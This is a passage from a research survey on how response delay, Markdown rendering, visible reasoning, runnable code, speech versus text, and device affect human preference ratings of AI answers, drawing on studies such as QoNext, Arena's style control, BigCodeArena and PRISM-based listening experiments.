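What raters take into account depends partly on what they are asked. *QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from telecommunications, where engineers use measurements such as delay to predict how satisfied people will be with a call or a video. More than 70 speakers of Chinese or English read stored answers to 54 questions. Each question had four answers, one for each combination of accurate or flawed and concise or padded. The text appeared at 100, 20 or 10 tokens a second, with a pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds at the start or at one of three later points.

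The raters scored each answer separately for overall impression, content and responsiveness, producing 15,174 valid sets of ratings. Overall impressions were highest at the fastest speed and dropped sharply at the slowest. Most raters tolerated a 3-second pause, but pauses of 5 and 7 seconds lowered the scores. The position of the pause mattered less, although a pause in the middle did slightly less harm than one nearer the beginning or end.

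The preference for speed seems to conflict with the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which a moderate pace did best. But Zhou and colleagues asked about the quality of the text, while Guo and colleagues intended their overall score to cover both the content and the service, so raters who marked down slow answers were using the score as intended. Even the fastest answers in *QoNext* also contained a pause of at least 3 seconds.

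Across the experimental conditions, the overall score correlated at 0.93 with content and 0.47 with responsiveness. These correlations depend on how much the answers differed in quality, so they are not fixed weights. Half of the answers contained deliberate factual or logical flaws, which made content vary widely. If all the answers had been about equally good, content would have explained less of the variation in the overall score and responsiveness more. Many arena votes are closer to that case, because they compare two competent models answering a simple question.

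The correlation between content and responsiveness was the weakest of the three, so raters can apparently tell the two apart to a considerable extent. Asking for both scores on the same page probably helps, because raters irritated by a slow answer can record that under responsiveness. A single question such as "Which answer is better?" does not let them do so. Delay can also affect ratings when the question is only about content. Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues rated the answers, not the service, and their ratings for thoughtfulness still rose with the delay. Thoughtfulness may be unusually susceptible to delay because it partly describes how someone produced an answer, and a pause can look like a sign of careful thought. The delay did not affect ratings for clarity and relevance, which can be judged from the words alone.

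A wait means something different in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. A language model wrote the replies, and each character began to speak 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the participant had finished. Participants found the slower characters less competent and less engaging, had a worse impression of them, and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the participants, 57% chose one of the three fastest characters as their favorite and 61% chose one of the three slowest as their least favorite, compared with the 33% expected by chance in each case.

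Delay accounted for 42% of the variation in how quick the characters seemed but only 6.5% in how competent they seemed (partial eta squared). Some characters filled the silence with a gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". These fillers made the longer delays feel shorter but did not reliably improve any other rating.

A nine-second delay improved people's opinions of a text assistant, but a 6.5-second delay worsened their opinions of a speaking one. One likely reason is that people leave much shorter gaps when they talk to each other. Maslych and colleagues cite research finding that people usually reply within a second and that a silence of more than four seconds suggests the conversation has broken down. Participants in the virtual reality experiment could also compare delays, because each met characters at all three speeds, whereas each user of the text assistant experienced only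 one delay.

### What people expect from a machine

Beliefs about which tasks are hard for a computer also affect how people interpret a delay. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and having to consult either a colleague or an algorithm. They learned that some predictions had come "immediately" and others "after a long pause", but did not experience the delays themselves.

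Participants judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm. The effects were small, with standardized differences of 0.25 and 0.15 for the colleague and −0.11 and −0.14 for the algorithm. In a later study with real rewards, people were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's sports predictions when it produced them quickly. Efendić and colleagues argue that slowness suggested effort in both cases, but that people gave the algorithm no credit for it because they consider prediction hard for a person and easy for an algorithm. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports the reverse.

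If the explanation is right, a delay should help an AI more when people think the task requires thought. The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that the delay affected ratings about equally whether people were creating something or giving advice. On compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found that answers with a wait about 2.7 times as long lost 3.5 points more often in conversations about science and technology, and won 4.1 points more often in those about culture and the arts. That is roughly the expected pattern, but the standard error for culture and the arts is 2.0 points. They also compared ten topics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and didn't use congestion in these estimates to separate the effect of the wait from the effects of its causes.

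Experience with chatbots can reverse the effect of even a short delay. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, had 202 people, mostly students, ask a chatbot for advice about mobile phone plans. The chatbot followed the same dialogs for everyone. It replied to some participants almost instantly and to others after an average of 2.3 seconds. Participants then rated its social presence, meaning how much the exchange felt like contact with another person, on a seven-point scale:

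| Participants | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |

Gnewuch and colleagues think that newcomers expected the chatbot to reply at a person's pace, while experienced users had learned that chatbots reply at once and found the delay odd. They did not assign people to the two groups, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result. They also ran the experiment before ChatGPT existed, and today's users may well have learned to expect a pause.

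Across all participants, social presence averaged 3.71 with instant replies and 3.76 with delayed ones. Without the question about experience, the researchers would have concluded that the delay made no difference. The near-zero effect of waiting on compar:IA's votes could hide a similar split by experience, because the site attracts both students trying chatbots in class and people who use them every day.

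## Formatted text, raw symbols and running code

However long an answer takes to arrive, software still has to turn its characters into something a person can read. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the model replies in Markdown. On most chat sites, the reader sees something like this:

> **Descaling a kettle**
>
> 1. **Fill** the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar.
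> 2. **Boil** it, then leave it for 20 minutes.
> 3. **Rinse** it twice before making tea.

On a page that doesn't render Markdown, the reader sees this:

```
### Descaling a kettle

1. **Fill** the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar.
2. **Boil** it, then leave it for 20 minutes.
3. **Rinse** it twice before making tea.
```

The reward model receives the characters in the second version either way.

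This answer is still easy to follow in its raw form because the numbers and line breaks survive. Tables suffer more, and equations fare worst, because models often write them in LaTeX, a typesetting notation that looks like program code until software draws it. The formula for solving a quadratic equation becomes:

```
x = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a}
```

Models differ in how much they depend on rendering. *MDEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models use Markdown, includes an example where GPT-4o mini writes equations in LaTeX and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes them in plain text. A page that doesn't render LaTeX would show the first model's equations as raw code but leave the second's readable, which could determine which answer wins.

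### Arena's adjustment for style

The best-known estimates of how much formatting affects human judgments come from Arena's votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, adds four features of each answer to the Bradley–Terry formula: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

```
P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

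z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B), then rescaled
```

Each *z* compares the two answers on one feature. The regression uses the votes to estimate each feature's coefficient, *γ*, together with the models' scores. Dividing by the total makes the comparison proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens gives a *z* of −0.02 before rescaling when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but −0.33 when they have 20 and 40. The division has an odd effect on formatting, because *z* reaches its maximum of 1 whenever one answer has bold phrases and the other has none, whether the first has one or forty.

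Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the analysis in April 2025 with emoji and tone as additional features. The coefficients were:

| Feature | 2024, length only | 2024, Markdown only | 2024, all four | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
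| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length matters far more than the other features. If the features are scaled in standard deviations, as is usual, the 2025 coefficients imply that an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins about 56% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation ahead on headers, lists and bold combined wins 51.6%. Much of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for length, since the coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length.

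The adjustment still moved some models a long way in the rankings. With all four features included, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A model that writes longer or more heavily formatted answers gains a small advantage in every vote, which is enough to pass rivals with similar scores. The 2025 analysis lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

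*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five classes by tone. The coefficients were 0.029 for very positive answers, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. Very negative answers probably escaped a penalty because some users ask for them, with prompts such as "Roast me". The emoji coefficient was close to zero, at −0.004. This fits *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), which found that people and GPT-4 both favored bold and lists but only GPT-4 favored emoji.

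Arena's 2025 coefficient for bold implies about 1.4% higher odds of winning per standard deviation, far below the 11% that Zilinskas and colleagues found on compar:IA. The gap has no obvious single cause, because the sites have different voters, languages and models, and the two analyses adjust for different things. The gap is a reason not to treat either number as a general measure of how much people like bold type.

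Arena doesn't seem to have published newer style coefficients, although its *FAQ* confirms that it still uses style control. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes Arena's open-source ranking package, which includes an example of a style-controlled ranking, so researchers can estimate coefficients from any set of votes that includes the answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models that search the web in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, it added a correction for voters' tendency to favor the left-hand answer in one type of comparison, for which it had recorded each answer's position. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and Markdown.

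Arena's page rendered the Markdown for every voter, so none of these coefficients measures the effect of rendering. The coefficient for bold describes asterisks that voters saw as bold type. It could be zero or negative on a page that showed the raw asterisks.

The coefficients also don't establish that formatting caused the votes. LMSYS notes that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, in which case the regression attributes some of the improvement to length. The same may be true of lists, because making one requires organizing the material, which may itself improve the answer. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown.

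### Markdown against plain text

A controlled test of rendering would show two groups the same answers, with the Markdown rendered for one group and raw for the other. We know of no such experiment, nor of a similar one for tables or equations, though studies of typesetting outside AI may well have tested those.

The nearest substitute is a comparison of Markdown with plain text in *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether people prefer answers in the form of custom web pages. The study used 92 prompts from Arena. Two raters judged each pair of results, choosing the left one, the right one or neither. They saw stored results, so generation speed could not affect their choices.

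Raters preferred Markdown in 81.1% of comparisons and plain text in 1.1%. With a second set of 100 prompts, mostly requests for information, the figures were 84.0% and 13.5%. These margins are far larger than Arena's coefficients. One likely reason is that most answers on Arena contain some Markdown and differ only in how much, whereas here one of the two answers had none. Raters comparing formats all day may also have paid more attention to appearance than someone who wanted an answer.

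However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rendering. The paper's label for the plain version, "LLM output without markdown", could mean the same answer with its formatting removed or a new answer written as plain prose. Neither version would show readers the raw symbols. Readers might dislike the kettle instructions more with unrendered asterisks than with the asterisks removed.

### The same answer with its reasoning on display

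Showing a model's reasoning can create the same mismatch between rater and reward model. When a site displays the reasoning above the answer, as compar:IA does, voters can read it, but developers may give the reward model only the answer.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this while holding the answers fixed. They asked high school graduates to judge answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers. The table shows how often each group judged answers to be correct.

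| Shown with the answer | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their results for the full reasoning don't support this, because showing it raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The groups are also too small for firm conclusions. With about 200 judgments per group, the overall difference of 7.2 points has a standard error of roughly 5 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person made eight judgments.

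The form of the panel may matter too. Reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users a summary, which had hardly any overall effect in this experiment. *ReTrace* (2025) compared raw reasoning text with two diagrams of the same reasoning. People judged correctness accurately in 17 of 18 cases with the text, and in 16 and 17 with the diagrams. But the questions were easy to check, so the layout had little chance to make a difference.

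Other experiments changed the content of visible reasoning as well as whether it was shown. *Watching AI Think* compared a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, one that displayed thoughts stressing expertise, and one that displayed none. People's ratings of empathy and trust differed among the three. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found the effects named in its title. But the original reasoning was too long to read, so the researchers had an AI condense it into three reasons for the final decision. Those summaries are closer to the one-sided arguments in the table than to a real reasoning panel.

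Displaying sources with an answer can also change how people judge it. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people two responses to a question, one objectively better, and asked which they trusted more. People then judged the same pair with an explanation added. Naming the sources raised trust most, but only for factual and technical questions. Since everyone saw the bare responses first, some of the change may come from having a second chance to think.

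### Code to read and code to run

What a person sees differs most from the raw text when the answer is a program. In the study by Leviathan and colleagues, raters saw custom web pages containing a map, a game or a simulation, where a text-only reward model would receive long stretches of code. Raters preferred these pages to Markdown answers in 82.8% of comparisons. However, the answers differed in content as well as format, and raters did not have to wait the minute or two that a page can take to generate.

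*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site where people can run code before they vote. Two unnamed models answer a request, and the site runs both programs in isolation and shows the results side by side. Users can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again. In one example, a user asks for a photo gallery that adapts to screen size. Both models write plausible code, but only one program produces a working, attractive gallery. The site shows nothing until both programs have finished running, so a faster model gains no advantage.

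Over five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had run. Two experienced programmers then ran the code from 470 of these conversations and voted without seeing the original vote. One agreed with the original vote in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%.

The votes became a benchmark called BigCodeReward, which measures how well AI judges predict them. Each of 15 judges chose between the two answers or declared a tie, once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as error messages and screenshots. Thirteen judges became more accurate with the results and two became less accurate. The median change was a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The table shows a selection:

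| Judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Among the 13 judges that improved, the average gain was 13.7 points for diagrams but only 3.4 for web pages. This is probably because a screenshot shows all of a diagram but only the opening view of a web page, and the people who voted typically clicked several times. Diagrams made up only 3% of the prompts, so their average is less certain. The other two judges, both InternVL3 models, did not improve, so adding a picture of what the rater saw doesn't always help. All 15 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may use screenshots better.

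The judges that Zhuo and colleagues call reward models are general-purpose models prompted to compare two answers, not Bradley–Terry models trained on votes. The benchmark shows that text alone leaves out information that helps predict these votes. A trained reward model that receives only text also lacks that information, but the benchmark does not measure how much accuracy it would lose.

The benchmark also can't show how often people change their minds after running a program, because people voted only after the code had run. A direct test would need a second group who judged the same programs only by reading them. The closest human comparison is between BigCodeArena's ranking and the coding ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people judge code from a static display. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.68. However, the sites had different users and prompts, and the comparison covers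 at most ten models, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

If the important differences between applications appear only after a click, better screenshots won't fully close the gap between judges and voters. Arena has tried having AI agents use the applications before judging them, a method it calls "Interaction-as-a-Judge". It reports that this improves both the evaluations and the applications that models later produce.

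## Answers read as text and answers heard as speech

A voice assistant can't show bold type or tables, and its listeners hear every word of an answer in order, at a speed the software sets. But many developers of speech models take answers from an existing text dataset and convert them to audio with a text-to-speech program, assuming that data suited to readers also suits listeners. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested this assumption by having one group read a set of answers and another group listen to them.

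### The experiment

The answers came from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between people and AI models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants chatted with 21 models and rated the answers to their own prompts on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The researchers told the models to keep each answer to 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the ratings.

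Broukhim and colleagues drew 100 prompts, each with two answers, from the conversations in which people could talk about anything. For a quarter of the prompts, they chose two answers that differed in length by at least 449 characters. They excluded refusals and offensive or distressing content, so the results don't cover sensitive topics. They then used the text-to-speech program Kokoro to turn all 200 answers into speech in the same neutral female voice.

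The researchers randomly assigned 106 people in the United States to read or listen, and analyzed the ratings of 94 of them. Each person was assigned 20 pairs, which gave each answer about nine ratings in each group. Both groups read the earlier conversation on the screen and then received the two answers one after the other. They rated each answer on a hidden scale like PRISM's, then picked a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each recording to the end once and could replay it afterwards. They averaged 136 seconds per pair, compared with 79 for readers.

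The recordings were ready to play, so the experiment left out the delays that made speaking characters in virtual reality seem less competent. The readers' task also differed from the usual one on voting sites, which normally show two written answers side by side.

### Which answer won

For each prompt, the researchers averaged each group's ratings and took the answer with the higher average as that group's winner. Readers and listeners had the same winner for 53 of the 100 prompts, when chance alone would give about 50.

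The effect of listening on preferences varied from prompt to prompt. On average, listening changed the gap between the two answers' ratings by 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This average is not very informative, because the choice of which rating to subtract from the other was probably arbitrary. A statistical model that let the effect differ between prompts fitted the ratings significantly better than one with a single effect, and the effects had a standard deviation of 12.9 points. For a typical prompt, listening moved the gap by roughly 10 points in one direction or the other.

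The largest reversal came from a request for an interesting fact about fish. One answer gave three facts in some detail and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts, by 82 points to 48, but listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58. Another user wanted a six-month story for professional wrestling. One answer, which lasted 72 seconds as speech, told a richer story but crowned the champion after three months and broke off partway through. Readers scored it below the other answer, by 45 to 73, but listeners scored it higher, by 90 to 73. A plot hole like this is easier to notice when reading than when listening.

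In the third case, an otherwise reasonable viewing recommendation continued into invented dialogue. Readers rated it 68 and the competing answer 66, while listeners rated it 34 and the competing answer 75.

These are the three most extreme cases out of 100, and each average comes from about nine people, so chance has probably exaggerated them. The type of question did not reliably predict where listening would matter. The difference in length between the two answers accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

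### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two groups of readers would also sometimes choose different winners, because nine ratings are a small sample. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers rather than differences between raters or random error. The reliability of one person's rating was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text. Averaging about nine ratings raised it to 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. The differences between audio and text were not statistically significant, so listeners were not clearly less reliable than readers.

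These reliabilities allow a rough estimate of the highest agreement anyone could expect. The calculation is ours and does not appear in the paper. Suppose that readers and listeners had identical underlying preferences, and that rating differences followed a normal distribution. Random error would still give some close pairs different winners, and the expected agreement would be:

```
agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(√(R_audio × R_text)) / π
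          = 1/2 + arcsin(√(0.806 × 0.738)) / π
          ≈ 0.78
```

The observed 53% is far below 78%, but the true ceiling is probably lower than 78%, because the reliabilities describe ratings of single answers and the winner depends on the difference between two. For example, if both answers to one prompt deserve about 85 and both answers to another deserve about 60, raters can easily tell the good pair from the mediocre one. This raises the measured reliability but doesn't help them choose within either pair. Subtracting one rating from the other removes whatever the two answers share and keeps the random error in both. It also removes a rater's general generosity, which helps, but probably not enough to offset the loss of reliability.

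PRISM's pairs make this problem worse. After the first turn of a conversation, both answers came from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that such answers were more alike and had closer scores. Of the 100 prompts, 64 came from these later turns. If half of the real variation among the answers lay between prompts, the ceiling would fall to the low or mid 70s, and a larger share would lower it further.

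Broukhim and colleagues also measured the noise directly on 30 of the prompts. They repeatedly split each group's raters into random halves and checked whether both halves chose the same winner. The halves agreed 54% of the time in the reading group and 56% in the listening group.

Average ratings from half a group are noisier than those from a whole group. After adjusting for this, we calculate that full groups with identical preferences would agree on about 59% of prompts, not far above the 53% observed on all 100 prompts. However, ratings on these 30 prompts were less reliable than on the full set, and with so few prompts every percentage is uncertain by 12 points or more. Some idea of the noise in the full set comes from comparing individuals with their groups. One person's rating favored the same answer as their whole group's average on only about 60% of prompts, even though the average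 included that rating.

Agreement of 53% on 100 prompts has a 95% interval of about 43% to 63%. That is clearly below the ceiling if the ceiling is above 70%, but the gap could be mostly noise if the ceiling is near 60%. The paper's finding of "near-chance cross-modality agreement" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The prompt-by-prompt model is better evidence that listening changes preferences, because it estimates the effect separately from the noise. It is still unknown how often the change is large enough to reverse the winner.

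Noise is a less likely explanation for the results on forty prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, such as a request to expand on something. The winning answer differed between readers and listeners on 68% of these prompts, compared with 35% of the others. Noise alone would produce different winners at most half the time on average, and a result as lopsided as 68% would occur by chance in only about one case in 25. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that readers and listeners may care to different degrees about how well an answer follows from the conversation. They found the pattern after the fact, so it needs to be tested on new data.

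### Pace and memory

A reader can skip a dull sentence, jump to the end or go back. Studies of spoken search results show how much people rely on this. *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Text and Audio Search Interfaces* (Vtyurina, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) gave people five Google results for a question, as text or as audio, and asked them to pick the most useful, second most useful and least useful. It tested 69 online workers and 36 people in a laboratory. In both groups, the choices matched Google's order slightly less often when people listened, but listeners were not significantly worse at picking out the top result.

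The laboratory participants found listening more demanding than reading, with a median mental effort rating of 55 out of 100 for audio and 32.5 for text. In interviews, 16 of the 36 said they couldn't skim the audio, and 15 said they had to pay constant attention to avoid missing something. Fourteen complained about sentences that broke off. Nobody reported broken sentences or repetition as a problem in the text version, although the wording was the same. The listeners who disliked the invented dialogue similarly had to sit through material that readers could ignore.

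In *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023), 49 people judged whether passages answered a search query. Listeners were as accurate as readers, but with passages of more than 120 words they took about twice as long and their judgments were less reliable. Participants judged one passage at a time, so they had less to remember than someone comparing two or more results.

In a meta-analysis of 46 studies, Clinton-Lisell (2021) found no reliable overall difference in comprehension between reading and listening. Reading had a small advantage of 0.13 standard deviations when readers set their own pace, and an advantage of 0.36 on questions that required inference. Listeners may therefore understand each sentence of an answer and still miss that its parts don't fit together, as with the wrestling story.

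### Length counts for less

In the PRISM experiment, both readers and listeners rated longer answers higher, but the effect was stronger for readers. Each one-standard-deviation increase in length (apparently the unit of the analysis) raised ratings by 4.92 points in text and 3.52 in audio. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of a text feature on ratings depends on the interface. The evidence for it is weak, because the p-value was 0.045 and the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 3 points.

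Readers can see at a glance that an answer is long and may take its length as a sign of thoroughness, while listeners have to spend time on every extra word. In *Results Presentation Methods for a Spoken Conversational Search System*, Trippas, Spina and colleagues (2015) report an experiment that found a similar pattern with search results. People preferred full-length summaries to shortened ones when reading. When listening, they had no clear preference overall, but they preferred the shortened version for queries with a single clear meaning.

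Developers who replace human listeners with AI judges may bring back the preference for length. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken answers that had been rated as ties, where one answer was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every AI judge tested tended to choose the longer answer.

### Smaller gaps and the second answer

Listeners picked a winner when the difference between answers was smaller. When they preferred one answer, their ratings of the two differed by 27.9 points on average (median 20), compared with 41.7 points (median 34) for readers. In the 30-prompt subsets, the listeners' gap was still smaller after the researchers adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings. Listeners did not call more ties than readers in the one subset for which the paper gives tie rates, where about a third of each group's judgments were ties.

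If a developer converts ratings into preference labels and treats every gap below 25 points as a tie, the labels keep most of the readers' winners but lose more than half of the listeners'. Asking people directly for a winner avoids this problem but doesn't record how strong each preference is.

Listeners and readers also both favored whichever answer came second, by about the same amount (roughly 2.6 points), so the bias comes from receiving answers one after the other and not from sound. In practice it will affect speech more, because nobody can listen to two answers at once. In nearly a quarter of the audio comparisons, the listener went back to the first recording after hearing the second. Alternating the order across raters cancels the bias in an average but not in individual labels, where 2.6 points can decide a close pair.

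### Other voices and a spoken conversation

Broukhim and colleagues repeated the experiment on 30 prompts with three other synthetic voices and 48 new listeners. The table compares the new listeners with the original groups on the same prompts. The length column gives the change in rating as answers get longer, in the same units as before.

| How people received the answers | Words a minute | Average gap when choosing a winner | Effect of length |
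|---|---|---|---|
| Read as text | – | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| Original female voice | 158 | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Male voice | 144 | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Higher female voice | 131 | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| Voice with the most varied pitch | 200 | 36.7 | 6.7 |

Listeners judged answers more as readers did when they heard the voice with the most varied pitch. This suggests that flat delivery makes answers seem more alike, although the difference between this voice and the original was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This voice also came from different software and spoke faster, so pitch may not explain the difference.

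The effect of length differed significantly between voices. It was weakest with the two slowest voices and strongest with the fastest, where it exceeded the effect in text. This fits the idea that listeners mark down long answers because of the time they take, but the evidence is weak, with only four voices and 15 to 17 listeners for each new one. Still, the claim that audio reduces length bias may be true only of voices that speak at a moderate pace.

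Speech quality and content were also hard to separate. When a listener rated an answer's sound one standard deviation higher, the rating for its content was 7.8 points higher. Poor sound may have lowered the content rating, or people who liked an answer may have rated its sound more generously.

Another variation used 30 prompts with an earlier conversation, which people heard instead of read. When one voice spoke both parts, the average gap on decisive choices was 16.5 points, but nearly half of these listeners gave almost every answer a similar rating, so the result is hard to interpret. When the user and the assistant had different voices, the gap was 29.1 points, close to the readers' 31.9. In both versions, the effect of length was too small to detect.

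All of these voices were synthetic, and the choice of synthetic voice also matters. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played people the same customer-service lines in voices from six commercial systems. Listeners tended to prefer faster speech, more varied pitch and fewer pauses between clauses. The systems that sounded most human were not always the ones people most wanted to talk to. Researchers who test only one voice can therefore mistake a reaction to that voice for a reaction to speech in general.

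The wording also put speech at a disadvantage, because PRISM's models wrote answers to be read on a screen. The experiment is a fair test of converting text data to speech, but answers written for listeners might narrow the difference. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) trained models to write such answers.

### The people who asked the questions

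PRISM's original participants rated answers to their own prompts, whereas Broukhim and colleagues' raters judged answers to strangers' prompts. The average rating from raters who read the answers differed from the original participants' average by only 0.4 points, but raters who listened scored the answers 7.3 points higher than the original participants did.

Like a shared delay, this general generosity cancels out when two answers are compared, so it would not affect preference labels. The match between readers and askers covers only averages, so it doesn't show that they would prefer the same answers. Two groups can have the same average and still disagree about which answer in each pair is better.

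People who ask a question and outsiders who rate the answers have good reason to disagree. The person who asked about fishes knew whether one fact would do, while the raters had to guess. Kirk and colleagues found that even people who typed nearly identical prompts preferred different answers. Someone using a voice assistant usually asks a question and then hears the reply. PRISM's participants asked questions but read the replies, and the later listeners heard replies to other people's questions, so neither group did both.

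## Device, page layout and the rater's task

A rater may see an AI's answer on a phone or a wide monitor, alone or next to a rival answer, and may be told to judge one quality in particular. Any of these conditions can change a preference label. The changed label isn't always a mistake, because it may be a sound judgment on a slightly different question.

### Reading on a phone

No experiment appears to have compared people's judgments of the same AI answers on phones and on computers. Any effect of the device must therefore be inferred, mostly from research on web search.

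In that research, the closest equivalent to an answer's length is the length of a snippet, the short summary under each search result. In *What snippet size is needed in mobile web search?*, Kim, Thomas and colleagues (2017) compared snippets of one line, two to three lines, and six or more lines on phones (the line counts are from Kim's *Understanding search behaviour on mobile devices*). People looking for information were slower with long snippets, because they read for longer and scrolled more, and they were no more accurate. Kim and colleagues recommend two or three lines on a phone, although some earlier studies had favored long snippets on desktop screens.

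McReynolds (2015), in *Effects of Summary Length and Line Spacing on Fixations, Decision Time, Correctness*, found a similar result on a phablet, a very large phone. Longer summaries slowed people's decisions without making them more or less correct. But *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search* (2019) concluded from an experiment with 31 people that the best length may depend on the task.

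In *Using Information Scent to Understand Mobile and Desktop Web Search Behavior*, Ong, Järvelin and colleagues (2017) gave 72 students the same six topics to research, half on a laptop with a 15-inch screen and half on a phone. The laptop showed eight search results without scrolling and the phone showed three. Everyone's first search on a topic brought up a prepared page of ten results, and participants ticked the ones they thought relevant.

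| Average per topic | Laptop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 267 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Searches | 2.67 | 1.92 |
| Results opened after the first search | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Relevant results ticked on the first page | 1.70 | 1.77 |

Phone users searched and read less but found about as many relevant results on the first page. We calculate from the published averages that the difference in time is about 0.4 standard deviations, while the difference in relevant results is 0.06 and could easily be due to chance.

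One of the prepared pages is a stronger test because its four relevant results were in fourth to seventh place, where laptop users could see them all at once but phone users had to scroll to see any. Laptop users ticked 45% of these results, compared with 42% for phone users. With about 36 people in each group, the 3-point gap has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so phone users could still be at a moderate disadvantage. *Eye-tracking analysis of user behavior and performance in web search* also compared a desktop screen with a phone-sized one and found that people had more trouble extracting information from the small screen, but their speed and accuracy did not differ significantly.

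These studies suggest that reading on a phone takes more effort but doesn't make readers much more likely to be wrong. If so, a phone user who prefers the shorter of two AI answers may be right that it is better to read on a phone. Device and situation can also change which content is best. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for hotels in London. Someone planning a trip at a desk may want to compare prices across several areas, while someone using a smartwatch in heavy rain in central London needs a recommendation.

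Small screens might also make it more important to put the main point first. In another experiment in his thesis, Kim had phone users either scroll through search results or turn pages. Those who scrolled took longer to find the correct result, especially when it was beyond the first screen, and they showed less interest in results lower down even when these were relevant. Phone users might likewise take longer to find an AI answer's conclusion, or pay it less attention, if the answer opens with background and puts the conclusion at the end. The comparison is imperfect, however, because people use search results to decide what to open, whereas an AI answer is usually what they came to read.

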